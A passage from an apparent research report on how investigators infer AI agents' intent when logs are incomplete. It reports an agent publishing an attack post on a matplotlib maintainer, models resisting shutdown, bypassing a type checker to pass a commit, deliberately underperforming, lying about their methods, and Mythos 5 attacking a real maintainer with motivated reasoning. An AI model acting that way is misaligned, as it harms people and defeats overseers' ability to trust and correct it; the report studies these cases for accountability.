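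The evidence for keeping full logs also comes from settings where privacy was easy to protect. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which found that missing inputs make failures harder to locate, used public tasks with no real users, and its researchers removed possible personal identifiers before release. They suggest replacing sensitive fields with hashes or redacted text where necessary, but an investigator may need those fields.

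Separating storage from access meets part of the objection. Shah and Kathrotia propose hashing identifiers in the ordinary log and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. The hashes should use a secret key. Without one, if a status check can return only "active", "retired" or an error, anyone can hash all three and see which one matches. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record. Redacting text when it is read, rather than when it is saved, lets an authorized investigator still see the approval line.

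Companies can also keep less. The software could hold each run's full text temporarily and save it only if the agent did something hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money, or if the run was picked for a random sample. Investigators need that sample as a baseline of decisions that did not end in damage.

Time limits are harder to set when an agent has a long-term memory. Shah and Kathrotia say that a company must keep the conversation behind a stored memory for as long as it keeps the memory, or later investigators cannot trace where the memory came from. If a customer asks the company to erase that conversation, the company can erase the memory too. Erasing only the conversation would leave a gap in the records for later investigations.

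## When the missing input may be a person's instruction

A company can choose which of its own agent's inputs to store, but people who investigate a stranger's agent can see only what it did in public, because the operator holds the rest. The input they most want is often a message from the operator telling the agent to act, which the operator may have reasons to hide.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that outsiders can never tell from a single action whether a person instructed the agent. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, some private instruction would have led it to write the same post. That is true, and it leaves the probability of a hidden instruction anywhere from 0 to 1. But some instructions are far less likely than others, and side evidence such as timing can rule some out. The paper allows one partial exception based on timing. An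 agent that responds to an unforeseen event faster than a person could write and send an order probably acted on its own. A slow response doesn't show whether there was an order, and even a fast one could follow from an order given in advance.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project did not accept changes made by AI agents alone. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, and linked to it in a comment accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) reproduced the comment the next day in *12th February 2026*.

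The public could read the code change, the discussion and the agent's blog, including a later apology. GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, also showed when the agent had been active. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used these times to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours into that period. Only the operator had the messages the agent received, its memory, and its SOUL.md, a file that sets an agent's personality in the OpenClaw framework.

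The operator came forward anonymously about a week later in a statement on the agent's own blog. Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* questions whether this person was genuine, but whoever wrote the statement at least had access to the blog. The operator released the SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator also quoted a few short messages, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" appears between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

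The operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and private server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* Any message logs and earlier versions of the SOUL.md stored there are gone.

### Which instructions the evidence rules out

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator did not instruct, review or approve the attack. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. The table applies his definition of autonomy to messages the operator might have sent.

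| Possible hidden input | Would it overturn the claim of autonomy? | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished text of the attack | Yes | Strong: speed, style and invented facts |
| An order to attack Shambaugh | Yes | Weak: the operator's denial and apparent lack of motive |
| Approval of a draft | Yes | Weak: the operator's denial |
| A standing order to attack anyone who rejects its code | Yes | Moderate: the released SOUL.md contains no such order |
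| "Respond how you want" | No | None: the operator admits sending messages like this |

The evidence against a human author is good. The agent published several long posts in quick succession, with factual errors typical of language models, whereas the operator's statement is rambling and misspelled. But the operator could have sent a ten-word order in a few seconds at any time during the 59 hours. Even if investigators ruled out a human author, Shambaugh's 75% for autonomy would rise only to 79% (75/95), and the odds of autonomy against an order would still be 75 to 20.

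Telling those two explanations apart means relying on less direct evidence. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. But the operator let the agent run for six more days and never gave a name. The agent wrote that its operator did not tell it to stop arguing until after the incident, but it claimed in the same comment that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. The agent's blog contained a nearly identical copy of the SOUL.md, but the operator could write to that blog, so the copy is not independent confirmation.

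The odds also depend on how often agents publish such attacks unprompted. Suppose an agent publishes an attack after 1 in 100 rejections without an order and 90 in 100 with one (invented figures). Leaving the other evidence aside, odds of 75 to 20 against an order would then imply that operators give an order after about one rejection for every 340 where they don't. If unprompted attacks follow only 1 in 1,000 rejections, the same odds would imply one for every 3,400. Investigators could estimate the unprompted rate by giving the SOUL.md and the public discussion to several models and counting the attacks. The estimate would be rough, because the operator switched between models from several companies and the agent's memory is missing. Re-runs also wouldn't show how often operators give such orders.

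A single record might still settle whether there was an order. No company saw the whole run, because the operator switched between companies' models, but each request to a model contains the full context for that call. The company whose model decided to write the attack therefore received any order in the context at that moment. If it kept the request, investigators could read the order or confirm that there was none. They might still not learn who wrote "Don't stand down", because the file included an invitation for the agent to edit it and the operator does not know when that line appeared.

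### Inferring human prompting from posting times

Shambaugh's 5% estimate for a human author rests partly on *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. He cites it as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity, but Li estimated the share of accounts whose posting times suggested human influence.

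Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule called a heartbeat, every four hours or more according to Li. Li reasons that an agent left alone will post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it at odd moments will make the intervals irregular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for perfectly regular posting. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

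| Li's label | Accounts | Share of classifiable accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Manski's method turns these counts into ranges. If the labels are right, between 54.8% and 84.7% of the 9,838 classifiable accounts were human-influenced, depending on how many of the unclear ones were. Across all 55,932 accounts, the range is 9.6% to 97.3%. Applying the 54.8% to the whole platform would assume that people who tried an agent once or twice used it the same way as people who kept one running.

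Even the claim about classifiable accounts depends on accurate labels. If more than 468 of the 5,387 "human-influenced" labels (about 9%) are wrong, the lower limit falls below half, and the data no longer show that most classifiable accounts were human-influenced.

### Why an agent left alone may post irregularly

An agent that wakes every four hours might not post every time. If it posts on a random share q of its heartbeats, its long-run coefficient of variation is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is above 75%. An agent that posts on half its heartbeats would have a coefficient of 0.71, and Li would label it unclear even though nobody prompted it. If it also has busy and quiet days, the coefficient can exceed 1.

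*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists other innocent causes of irregular posting, such as replies to mentions, retries after an error, a laptop shutting down and an owner running out of tokens. Lewis concludes that regular posting can prove automation, but irregular posting is only weak evidence of a human. One agent in the study posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, which no human typist could do.

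*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known counter-evidence. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of a 40-day period, 99 acted irregularly, with coefficients well above 0.7. Their median intervals were below four minutes, and the busiest agent's was 0.012 seconds. These agents were plainly automated, so irregular timing alone cannot show that a person was typing or prompting.

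However, the finding does not give an error rate for Li's labels. It combines posts and comments, whereas Li left out comments because agents may write them in reaction to others rather than on their own schedule. The 100 most active agents are also unusual, and a script that floods the site may be following its owner's instructions exactly. The same paper describes a heartbeat of 30 minutes rather than four hours, so the regular rhythm Li looked for may have differed between agents.

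### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li did not know the true status of any account, so used an unplanned outage to check the labels. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and every agent needed new login credentials afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall and takes the difference as confirmation that the labels detect human involvement. However, the study's main figure for irregular accounts is 54.8%, not 36.9%.

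The shutdown itself can make a regular agent look irregular, which is a serious problem for this test. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times before the shutdown and 20 times after it, with a 44-hour gap between. Its coefficient of variation is about 1.3, so it counts as human-influenced. Li removed intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown. The accounts that came back within six hours had probably posted before it, so most of them would contain this gap, while the many accounts that joined later would not. The high share of irregular accounts could appear even if nobody had prompted any of them.

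The reasoning is also weak. If every agent needed a person to restore its access, a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but it is little evidence of who chose the agent's words. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains that heartbeat agents returned first because they didn't need a person to reconnect them. That explanation contradicts the account of the login reset, yet Li counts both results as support.

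Even the dates are uncertain. The exact times Li gives are 68 hours apart, though a start one day later would fit the 44 hours. Either start date would have the site offline for all of 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day, and Lewis quotes a post from the same day.

Li checked two other expected signs of human influence, promotional language and the profiles of the agents' owners, but neither was significantly associated with posting times. Li argues that they capture different kinds of influence. That is possible, but it leaves the labels without independent support.

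### What remains of the claim

The study became known for concluding that humans were behind Moltbook's most famous posts, in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. Li traced six such themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first posters had a timing label, and 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four such accounts drawn at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

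Li also points out that the themes became rarer after the shutdown, as they would if people had to keep prompting them. Hostility to humanity fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions, became 3.9 times rarer, a bigger drop than consciousness or the religion had. This phrase serves as a negative control, showing that a theme can become rarer for reasons other than a lack of human prompting.

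The case for doubting the famous posts is stronger if it doesn't rely on the timing labels. Li cites security research showing that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and a press investigation that found people could post directly as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which is good evidence of coordinated scripts. A striking post on Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that an agent came up with the idea unprompted, but nobody can tell from posting times what share of accounts humans prompted.

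Regular posting does not rule out a human instruction either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, and can use them to order spam. An agent could follow such an order every four hours. Even Li's 1,510 "autonomous" accounts may therefore have been following their owners' instructions, which raises the upper limit for human instruction to 100%.

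Li suggests experiments in which researchers know which agents humans have prompted. These would measure how often the timing labels are wrong, but the error rate on Moltbook could still differ. Researchers could more directly ask for the configuration files and message logs of randomly chosen accounts. With complete records for 200 accounts, they could estimate the share acting on specific instructions to within about 7 percentage points, although the range would widen again if some owners refused to share their logs.

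## What missing inputs do to a claim about intent

The blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer would read the same whether the agent was following its operator's orders or acting on its own. Investigators often want to know which happened, because an agent that knowingly works against people calls for a different response from one that followed orders or misunderstood them. The answer depends on what the agent believed when it acted, and an agent gets most of its beliefs about a particular situation from its context. An unlogged input can therefore overturn a claim about intent even when it hardly changes the action rate.

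### Defining intent

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent relative to an epistemic state, which combines the probabilities an agent assigns to different ways the world might work with the value it places on each possible outcome. An agent intends an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin is having lunch with a friend, because the cousin stands between him and an inheritance. He would have planted it even if it could not hurt the friend, so he intended only the cousin's death.

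*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to AI agents. By its basic definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

Ward and colleagues' definition also corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose a recommender system is built to maximise watching time, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result the system can get. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, although it can't influence whether the user does. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes it can influence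 that outcome.

Another of their examples shows that intent depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets nervous, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

Nobody can inspect an AI agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. They guarantee the outcome by other means and see whether the agent acts differently. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

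The test matches the definition only if the agent makes the best choice under every change to its environment, changes course only when it gains by doing so, and shares the observer's picture of the environment. Ward and colleagues give a case where the test gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to know the method already. The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to the danger, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user the method.

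In the backup case, the investigators could tell the agent that a scheduled job will free the same disk space that night. If the deletion rate then falls from 12% to 2% (an invented figure), freeing space was probably one of the agent's reasons. But that result holds only for the page they used in the re-runs. If the page also included an approval, the agent might delete the volume because someone told it to, and mentioning the scheduled job might not lower the deletion rate.

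### Misalignment or mistake

Safety researchers usually ask a narrower question about a harmful action. They call it misalignment if the system knew it was going against its users' wishes and went ahead, and a mistake if it did the harm without realising. In the backup case, the answer depends on the missing page:

| What the missing page contained | Deletion rate | What the agent may have believed | Description of the deletion |
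|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 12% | That it had no approval, or that it needed none | Misalignment or mistake |
| A description of the volume as out of date | 35% | That the rule did not cover a disused volume | Probably a mistake |
| An approval | 90% | That it had permission | Obedience |

The command and the lost data are the same in every row. A page that repeated the ban on unapproved deletions would instead make the agent look worse than it does from the trace alone.

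Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let a judge assign blame using the beliefs an agent should have had. A doctor who harms a patient with a drug cannot plead ignorance of a printed warning he was too lazy to read. This standard gives the investigators little help, because what the agent should have believed about the approval also depends on the page. It does help with facts the agent could have checked elsewhere, such as in a register of approvals.

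### A robustness test for intent

The following test is this report's own application of partial identification to intent. A claim of intent stands only if it holds for every admissible content of the missing input, except any that the investigators have shown to be improbable.

Investigators first state what the agent must have believed for the claim to be true. For example, the claim "The agent deleted the backup knowing that it had no approval" fails if the unlogged page contained a convincing approval. The investigators then look for evidence that the page did not contain anything that would defeat the claim, such as an edit history with no approval in it. If the missing input was a status check that can return only "active", "retired" or an error, it could not have granted permission, so its absence from the log does not weaken the claim.

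When investigators can't rule out that a missing input contained something, they can estimate how likely it is. In the earlier example with invented weights, 1% of runbook pages contained an approval, but 6% of the pages that preceded a deletion did, so the probability that the unlogged page lacked an approval would be 94%. If one in eight of the relevant pages contained an approval instead of 1%, that probability would fall to about 53%.

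An agent that lacks an approval may still not know that it is missing. Suppose that in re-runs, the agent's reasoning acknowledges the missing approval before 40% of the deletions that follow a neutral page, 20% of those that follow an out-of-date page and none of those that follow an approval (invented figures). If these acknowledgements accurately reflect what the agent knows, the probability of a knowing violation is between 0% and 40%, depending on the page. Under the original weights it is 33%. A charge of deliberate rule-breaking would therefore be more likely wrong than right, even if someone proved that the page was neutral.

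### Model forensics

Model forensics means investigating why a model took a concerning action. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a two-step protocol. Researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about its motives. They then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour under one hypothesis but not another. Because there is no record of the true motive to check against, the paper judges hypotheses by whether independent experiments agree.

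Gerson and Aditya describe a case where this approach changed the diagnosis. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, built a test in which leading models resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. On further investigation, the instructions turned out to be unclear about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the instructions gave priority to the shutdown, the resistance disappeared, even when the prompt warned the model that it would be wiped and replaced.

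Suppose an investigator has a trace of such resistance but not the agent's standing instructions. The model defied those instructions if they gave priority to the shutdown, but it may only have been confused if they left the priority open. In the experiment, the model almost never resists after a clear instruction, so the resistance is strong evidence that the missing instructions were unclear. Under the robustness test, the investigator can then treat a clear instruction as unlikely.

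Another case concerns laziness. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, had to add a type checker to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the checker instead of fixing the errors, often after writing that the fixes would take a lot of work.

The researchers tested whether the model was avoiding effort by reducing the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly as the errors decreased. The researchers also described the situation to the model from the outside and asked what should be done. The model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task.

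*Model Incrimination* then looked for signs that Kimi K2 Thinking knew the developer would disapprove. The model could choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, with a narrow option that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. A model that wanted to hide its cheating should choose the narrow option more often after cheating, but Kimi K2 Thinking did not. This is only weak evidence that it did not know, because it may have suspected a test, failed to see how the narrow option would help it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination* therefore concludes that the preference for less effort is real, but reports limited confidence that the model did not know it was going against the user's wishes.

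### Whether o3 was confused

Intent is hardest to judge when confusion and a worse motive predict much the same behaviour. In the arithmetic test described earlier, where a document warned that high scorers would lose their arithmetic ability, OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly in 31.6% of runs. Gerson and Aditya suspected the cause was a sentence in the prompt about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed. Since the document said high scorers would not be deployed, a model could reasonably infer that the user wanted a low score.

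They removed the sentence and presented the warning as something the user had not meant the model to read, but kept the consequences in force. These edits had nearly eliminated deliberate underperformance in DeepSeek R1, and they reduced it to 0% in o3. They concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

A researcher on an earlier study of o3 disputed this in a public exchange. That study had concluded that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid consequences for its deployment or abilities. It found that o3 did badly when a high score threatened either, but not when a high score had only a trivial consequence, and that only a lot of explicit instruction removed the behaviour completely.

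Aditya and Gerson's side replied that a confused model would show the same pattern, because the sentence about deployment conflicts only with consequences that concern deployment. They asked for the comparison to be repeated without that sentence. The other researcher then shared results from a wider set of prompts, with 200 runs per condition. Under seven wordings, o3 did not underperform by a statistically significant amount when a high score meant updating a spreadsheet, losing points or a change in EU regulation. When the consequences were more serious, it still underperformed significantly under many of the wordings that left out the sentence about deployment.

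Aditya and Gerson's side accepted that these results answered the objection. They had already withdrawn the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, noting that they could not read its full chain of thought, but they remained confident about R1. The other researcher also warned that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehaviour disappear. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that they had designed their edits on R1 to remove only the confusion, then applied them to o3 without searching for a version that worked.

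The probability of necessity helps explain how both sides could have good data. If clarifying the user's wishes cuts the rate to zero, the confusion was necessary for the behaviour in that setting. If making the consequence trivial also cuts it to zero, the consequence was necessary too. Both can be necessary, so showing that one mattered does not rule out the other. The prompts without the confusing sentence are more informative because they remove one suspected cause and leave the other. They support the view that the consequences had some influence on o3, but neither side measured how much.

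The dispute depended on one sentence. If the logs had omitted that sentence, an investigator would have seen a model read a warning and then do badly on purpose, with no sign in the trace of anything that could have confused the model.

### What past behaviour can show

An investigator might try to infer an agent's beliefs and aims from a long record of its other decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out how much such a record can establish under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has an internal causal model and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

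Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. In the population the AI learned from, two patients in five have good blood pressure without the drug. Treatment A works for one of those two, and treatment B works for both.

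Nobody has seen how the other three patients would respond with better blood pressure, so treatment A might succeed in 20% to 80% of all patients, and treatment B in 40% to 100%. Treatment B could therefore be as much as 80 percentage points better than A or 40 points worse. This applies Manski's calculation for incomplete records to an agent's beliefs. An AI that had learned everything in the data could prefer either treatment, and the paper builds two internal models that fit all the observations and lead to opposite choices.

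The paper calls an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Prediction is easier when the new condition was already common in the observed environment. If 95 of every 100 patients had good blood pressure, the unseen part of each success rate would shrink from 60 percentage points to 5.

A missing input adds uncertainty about the conditions under which the agent decided. Suppose the maintenance agent asked for approval in each of 50 logged cases, all involving volumes in active use. Those cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a volume that a page had just described as out of date. The investigator has to find the set of possible decisions for each admissible page and take the union of these sets, which is at least as large as the largest of them. Grounding may also fail, because a false page can give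 the agent wrong beliefs about what its action will do.

Re-running the agent avoids part of this problem, since investigators can observe its choice in the new condition instead of predicting it. But the paper also proves that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent regards its own decision as harmful or unfair. Re-runs only provide more behaviour, so a finding of misalignment needs some other evidence of what the agent knew.

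### Recorded reasoning as evidence

If someone recorded the agent's chain of thought, it is the obvious place to look for evidence of intent, and it can be informative. In a guessing game where Kimi K2 Thinking could cheat by reading a file, Aditya and Gerson could predict whether the model cheated from whether it considered cheating in its reasoning, with an F1 score of 0.92.

An agent's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to what caused its decisions. In runs where Kimi K2.5 warned investors and had to justify its edits to the funding email, it cited protecting investors 97% of the time, the law 96% and ethical concerns 84%. Yet removing the ethical content from the files reduced the warnings far more than any other single change.

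Some influences also leave little trace in the text. In the test where DeepSeek R1 hid an earlier copy's tampering, naming an employee as the tamperer reduced the rate of hiding from 46.9% to 7.4%. When Aditya and Gerson instead regenerated the model's reasoning whenever a sentence mentioned who had written the note, the rate fell only to 33.0%. If both experiments measure the same influence, only about a third of it passed through sentences a reader could have identified.

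The most thorough evidence comes from a real incident in July 2026. During a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Its reasoning called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Taken at face value, this reasoning means the attack was a mistake.

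In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by editing what the model had read. They added up to 16 sentences to the summary that replaced its earlier messages, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools so that it could do no harm, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

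After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run, so it did not need to believe the maintainer was simulated in order to attack. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%).

The attack is about eight times less likely after an explicit ban, so an investigator with gaps in the record can treat an observed attack as evidence that the agent had not received one. But the attack happens just as often whether or not the model has read that the maintainer is real, so the investigator can't use it to infer whether a missing text contained that fact. That fact could still decide whether the attack was a mistake.

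Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

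An innocent belief in the chain of thought deserves more scrutiny than an incriminating one. A model that writes that its target is simulated and carries on may have adopted that belief because it allowed the model to carry on. That explanation doesn't work for a model that carries on after writing that the target is real. When the chain of thought doesn't address the issue, the omission is hard to interpret either way. Across the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs.

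Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. The model under investigation produced both the reasoning and the answers, and the follow-up runs were simulations. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often. OpenAI had a related problem: late in training, some of its models reasoned so elaborately about how they might be being tested that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an evaluation.

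When an input is missing, the agent's recorded reasoning is most useful as evidence of what the agent read, since it may contain a real name or ticket number that appears nowhere else in the trace. If the maintenance agent wrote only that the deletion was "authorised", it may have been repeating text from the page or talking itself into the deletion.

### Whether models have stable motives

All of this assumes that a model has motives and beliefs to find, which some researchers doubt. One part of a model's computation might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it, with nothing to resolve the conflict. In that case, the question "did it know?" may have no single answer, even if investigators recover the missing page.

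According to *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a fuller version of Aditya and Gerson's study, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases when asked straight after cheating, but never did so when it read the same kind of run as an outside observer. In another test, the researchers claimed to have no logs and warned that illegitimate solutions would lead to disqualification. The model lied in 4 of 20 cases, saying it had found the number by a proper search. Mythos 5 shows a similar split between what it does and what it says when asked.

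The wording of a question can also change what a model appears to believe. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would do real harm, six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where their answer was yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

A common reply is to treat a motive as a useful summary of behaviour rather than an object inside the model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt take this approach when they compare an AI to a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. On this view, Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy if "it avoids effort" correctly predicts what it does across many settings, as it did when the number of errors changed. Such predictions are enough for choosing safeguards, which depend on what the model will do next.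 They are less satisfactory for explaining one past action, because a tendency that holds across many runs may not have caused the action in that run.

Investigators can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting what they measured. For each admissible page, they can give the share of re-runs in which the agent deletes the volume and the share in which, when asked at the same point, it says the deletion would break the rule. If both shares are high for every page, the agent tends to break a rule it can recognise, whatever the missing page contained. If the second share drops to near zero once the page contains an approval, a charge of defiance depends on what was on the missing page.

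## From a range to a finding of fault

Finding out what caused the deletion does not settle who is at fault. In negligence law, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. The probability of necessity bears only on causation. If the runbook page truthfully described the volume as out of date, it may well have led to the deletion, but its author did nothing wrong. A breach can also cause no damage, as when a developer carelessly skips a safety test that the agent would have passed.

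### How one page moves the fault

What a claimant would have to prove, and against whom, depends on the text that nobody recorded. (EU law calls the operator the deployer.)

| What the page contained | Who may be at fault | What a claimant would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | The developer | Reasonable testing would have revealed how often the agent deletes without approval |
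| An approval from someone with no authority to give it | The page's author or the deployer | The author should have known better, or the deployer should not have let the agent take approvals from a runbook |
| A note from the user asking the agent to clear the volume | The user | The user should have known that the volume was a backup |
| An instruction planted by an outsider | The outsider, the deployer or the developer | The deployer's access controls were too weak, or the agent was too easy to fool |
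| A genuine approval from the responsible manager | Perhaps only the manager | The manager was careless in giving it |

Recovering the page would not settle the question in the last column, because a breach depends on a standard of conduct. Experts can disagree about what an agent should have done even when the logs are complete, as In and colleagues found.

Investigators test whether the page caused the deletion by replacing the page, but they test whether a developer's breach caused it by supplying what the developer left out. Suppose a careful developer would have made the deletion tool refuse any request without an entry in an approvals register, and the register had no entry for this volume. With that check in place, the deletion could not have happened if the missing page was harmless or out of date, so the omission was certainly necessary in both cases. If the page was a genuine approval,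 the manager who wrote it might also have made an entry in the register, and the deletion would then have gone ahead. The missing page therefore matters much less to a claim about the absent check than to a claim about the page. Both claims can succeed, because one deletion can have two necessary causes.

### More likely than not

Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes this as the "51% rule", under which a court treats an exposure as the cause of an outcome if the probability that it was the cause is above 50%. For the missing page, that means a probability of necessity above 0.5.

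Courts often have only statistics about groups of people, so lawyers look for a doubled risk. According to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), people frequently assert that a risk ratio above 2 is enough to establish causation on the balance of probabilities. Such a ratio is enough under the conditions for the bounds given earlier, and *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives this rule from those bounds.

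*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that a risk ratio below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below 50%. If a vaguely worded page raised the deletion rate from 12% to 18%, the risk ratio would be 1.5, and the probability of causation could be anything from 33% to 100%. A claimant with no other evidence would lose, but only because the claimant has to prove causation, and the page's author could not cite the ratio as proof that the page did not cause the deletion.

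A doubled risk is also weak evidence about a person who differs from the people in the study. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about two smokers with lung cancer, accepts the doubling rule only if nothing suggests that causation was more or less likely in the individual case. It adds that courts must weigh the result alongside all other evidence. Re-runs of an agent avoid this problem because they start from the context of the incident. But the two sides in the backup case disagree about what the agent read, whereas both sides in the lawsuits that *The Probability of Causation* considers agree that the patient took the drug.

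Sampling error matters when the risk ratio is near the threshold. *Causality and Association* mentions a stricter proposal that requires the lower 95% confidence limit of the ratio to exceed 2. Suppose the investigators measured both the 12% with filler and the 35% with the out-of-date page in 200 runs each. The ratio is 2.9, but its lower limit is 1.92, so the result fails the stricter test. With 400 runs each and the same rates, the lower limit would be 2.17, and the result would pass. Investigators who can do the extra runs should do them rather than leave this doubt in the report.

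### Greenland and Robins's objection

The share of deletions that a doubled risk accounts for is an excess share, meaning the extra cases among the exposed divided by all cases among the exposed. Epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that courts mistake this share for the probability of causation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls the confusion a common fallacy. It explains that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. The excess share can miss harms that the exposure only made happen sooner.

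*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem using two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later, but before the study ends. B and B's twin both survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed twins died, so the risk ratio is 1 and the excess share is zero. But the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed, so the probability of causation is 1.

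An agent can bring harm forward in the same way. Suppose an agent tidies a company's storage every month and, without any page, deletes a backup volume on the 25th in 40 of 100 runs. With a page calling the volume out of date, it deletes the volume on the 5th in the same 40 runs. A count at the end of the month would show no effect from the page. But if a disk fails on the 10th and the company needs the backup, it is already gone in 40 runs with the page and in none without it. The outcome should therefore include the time, by counting the runs in which the volume was gone before the disk failed. Re-runs that stop after one model call cannot provide this count because they do not show what the agent would have done later.

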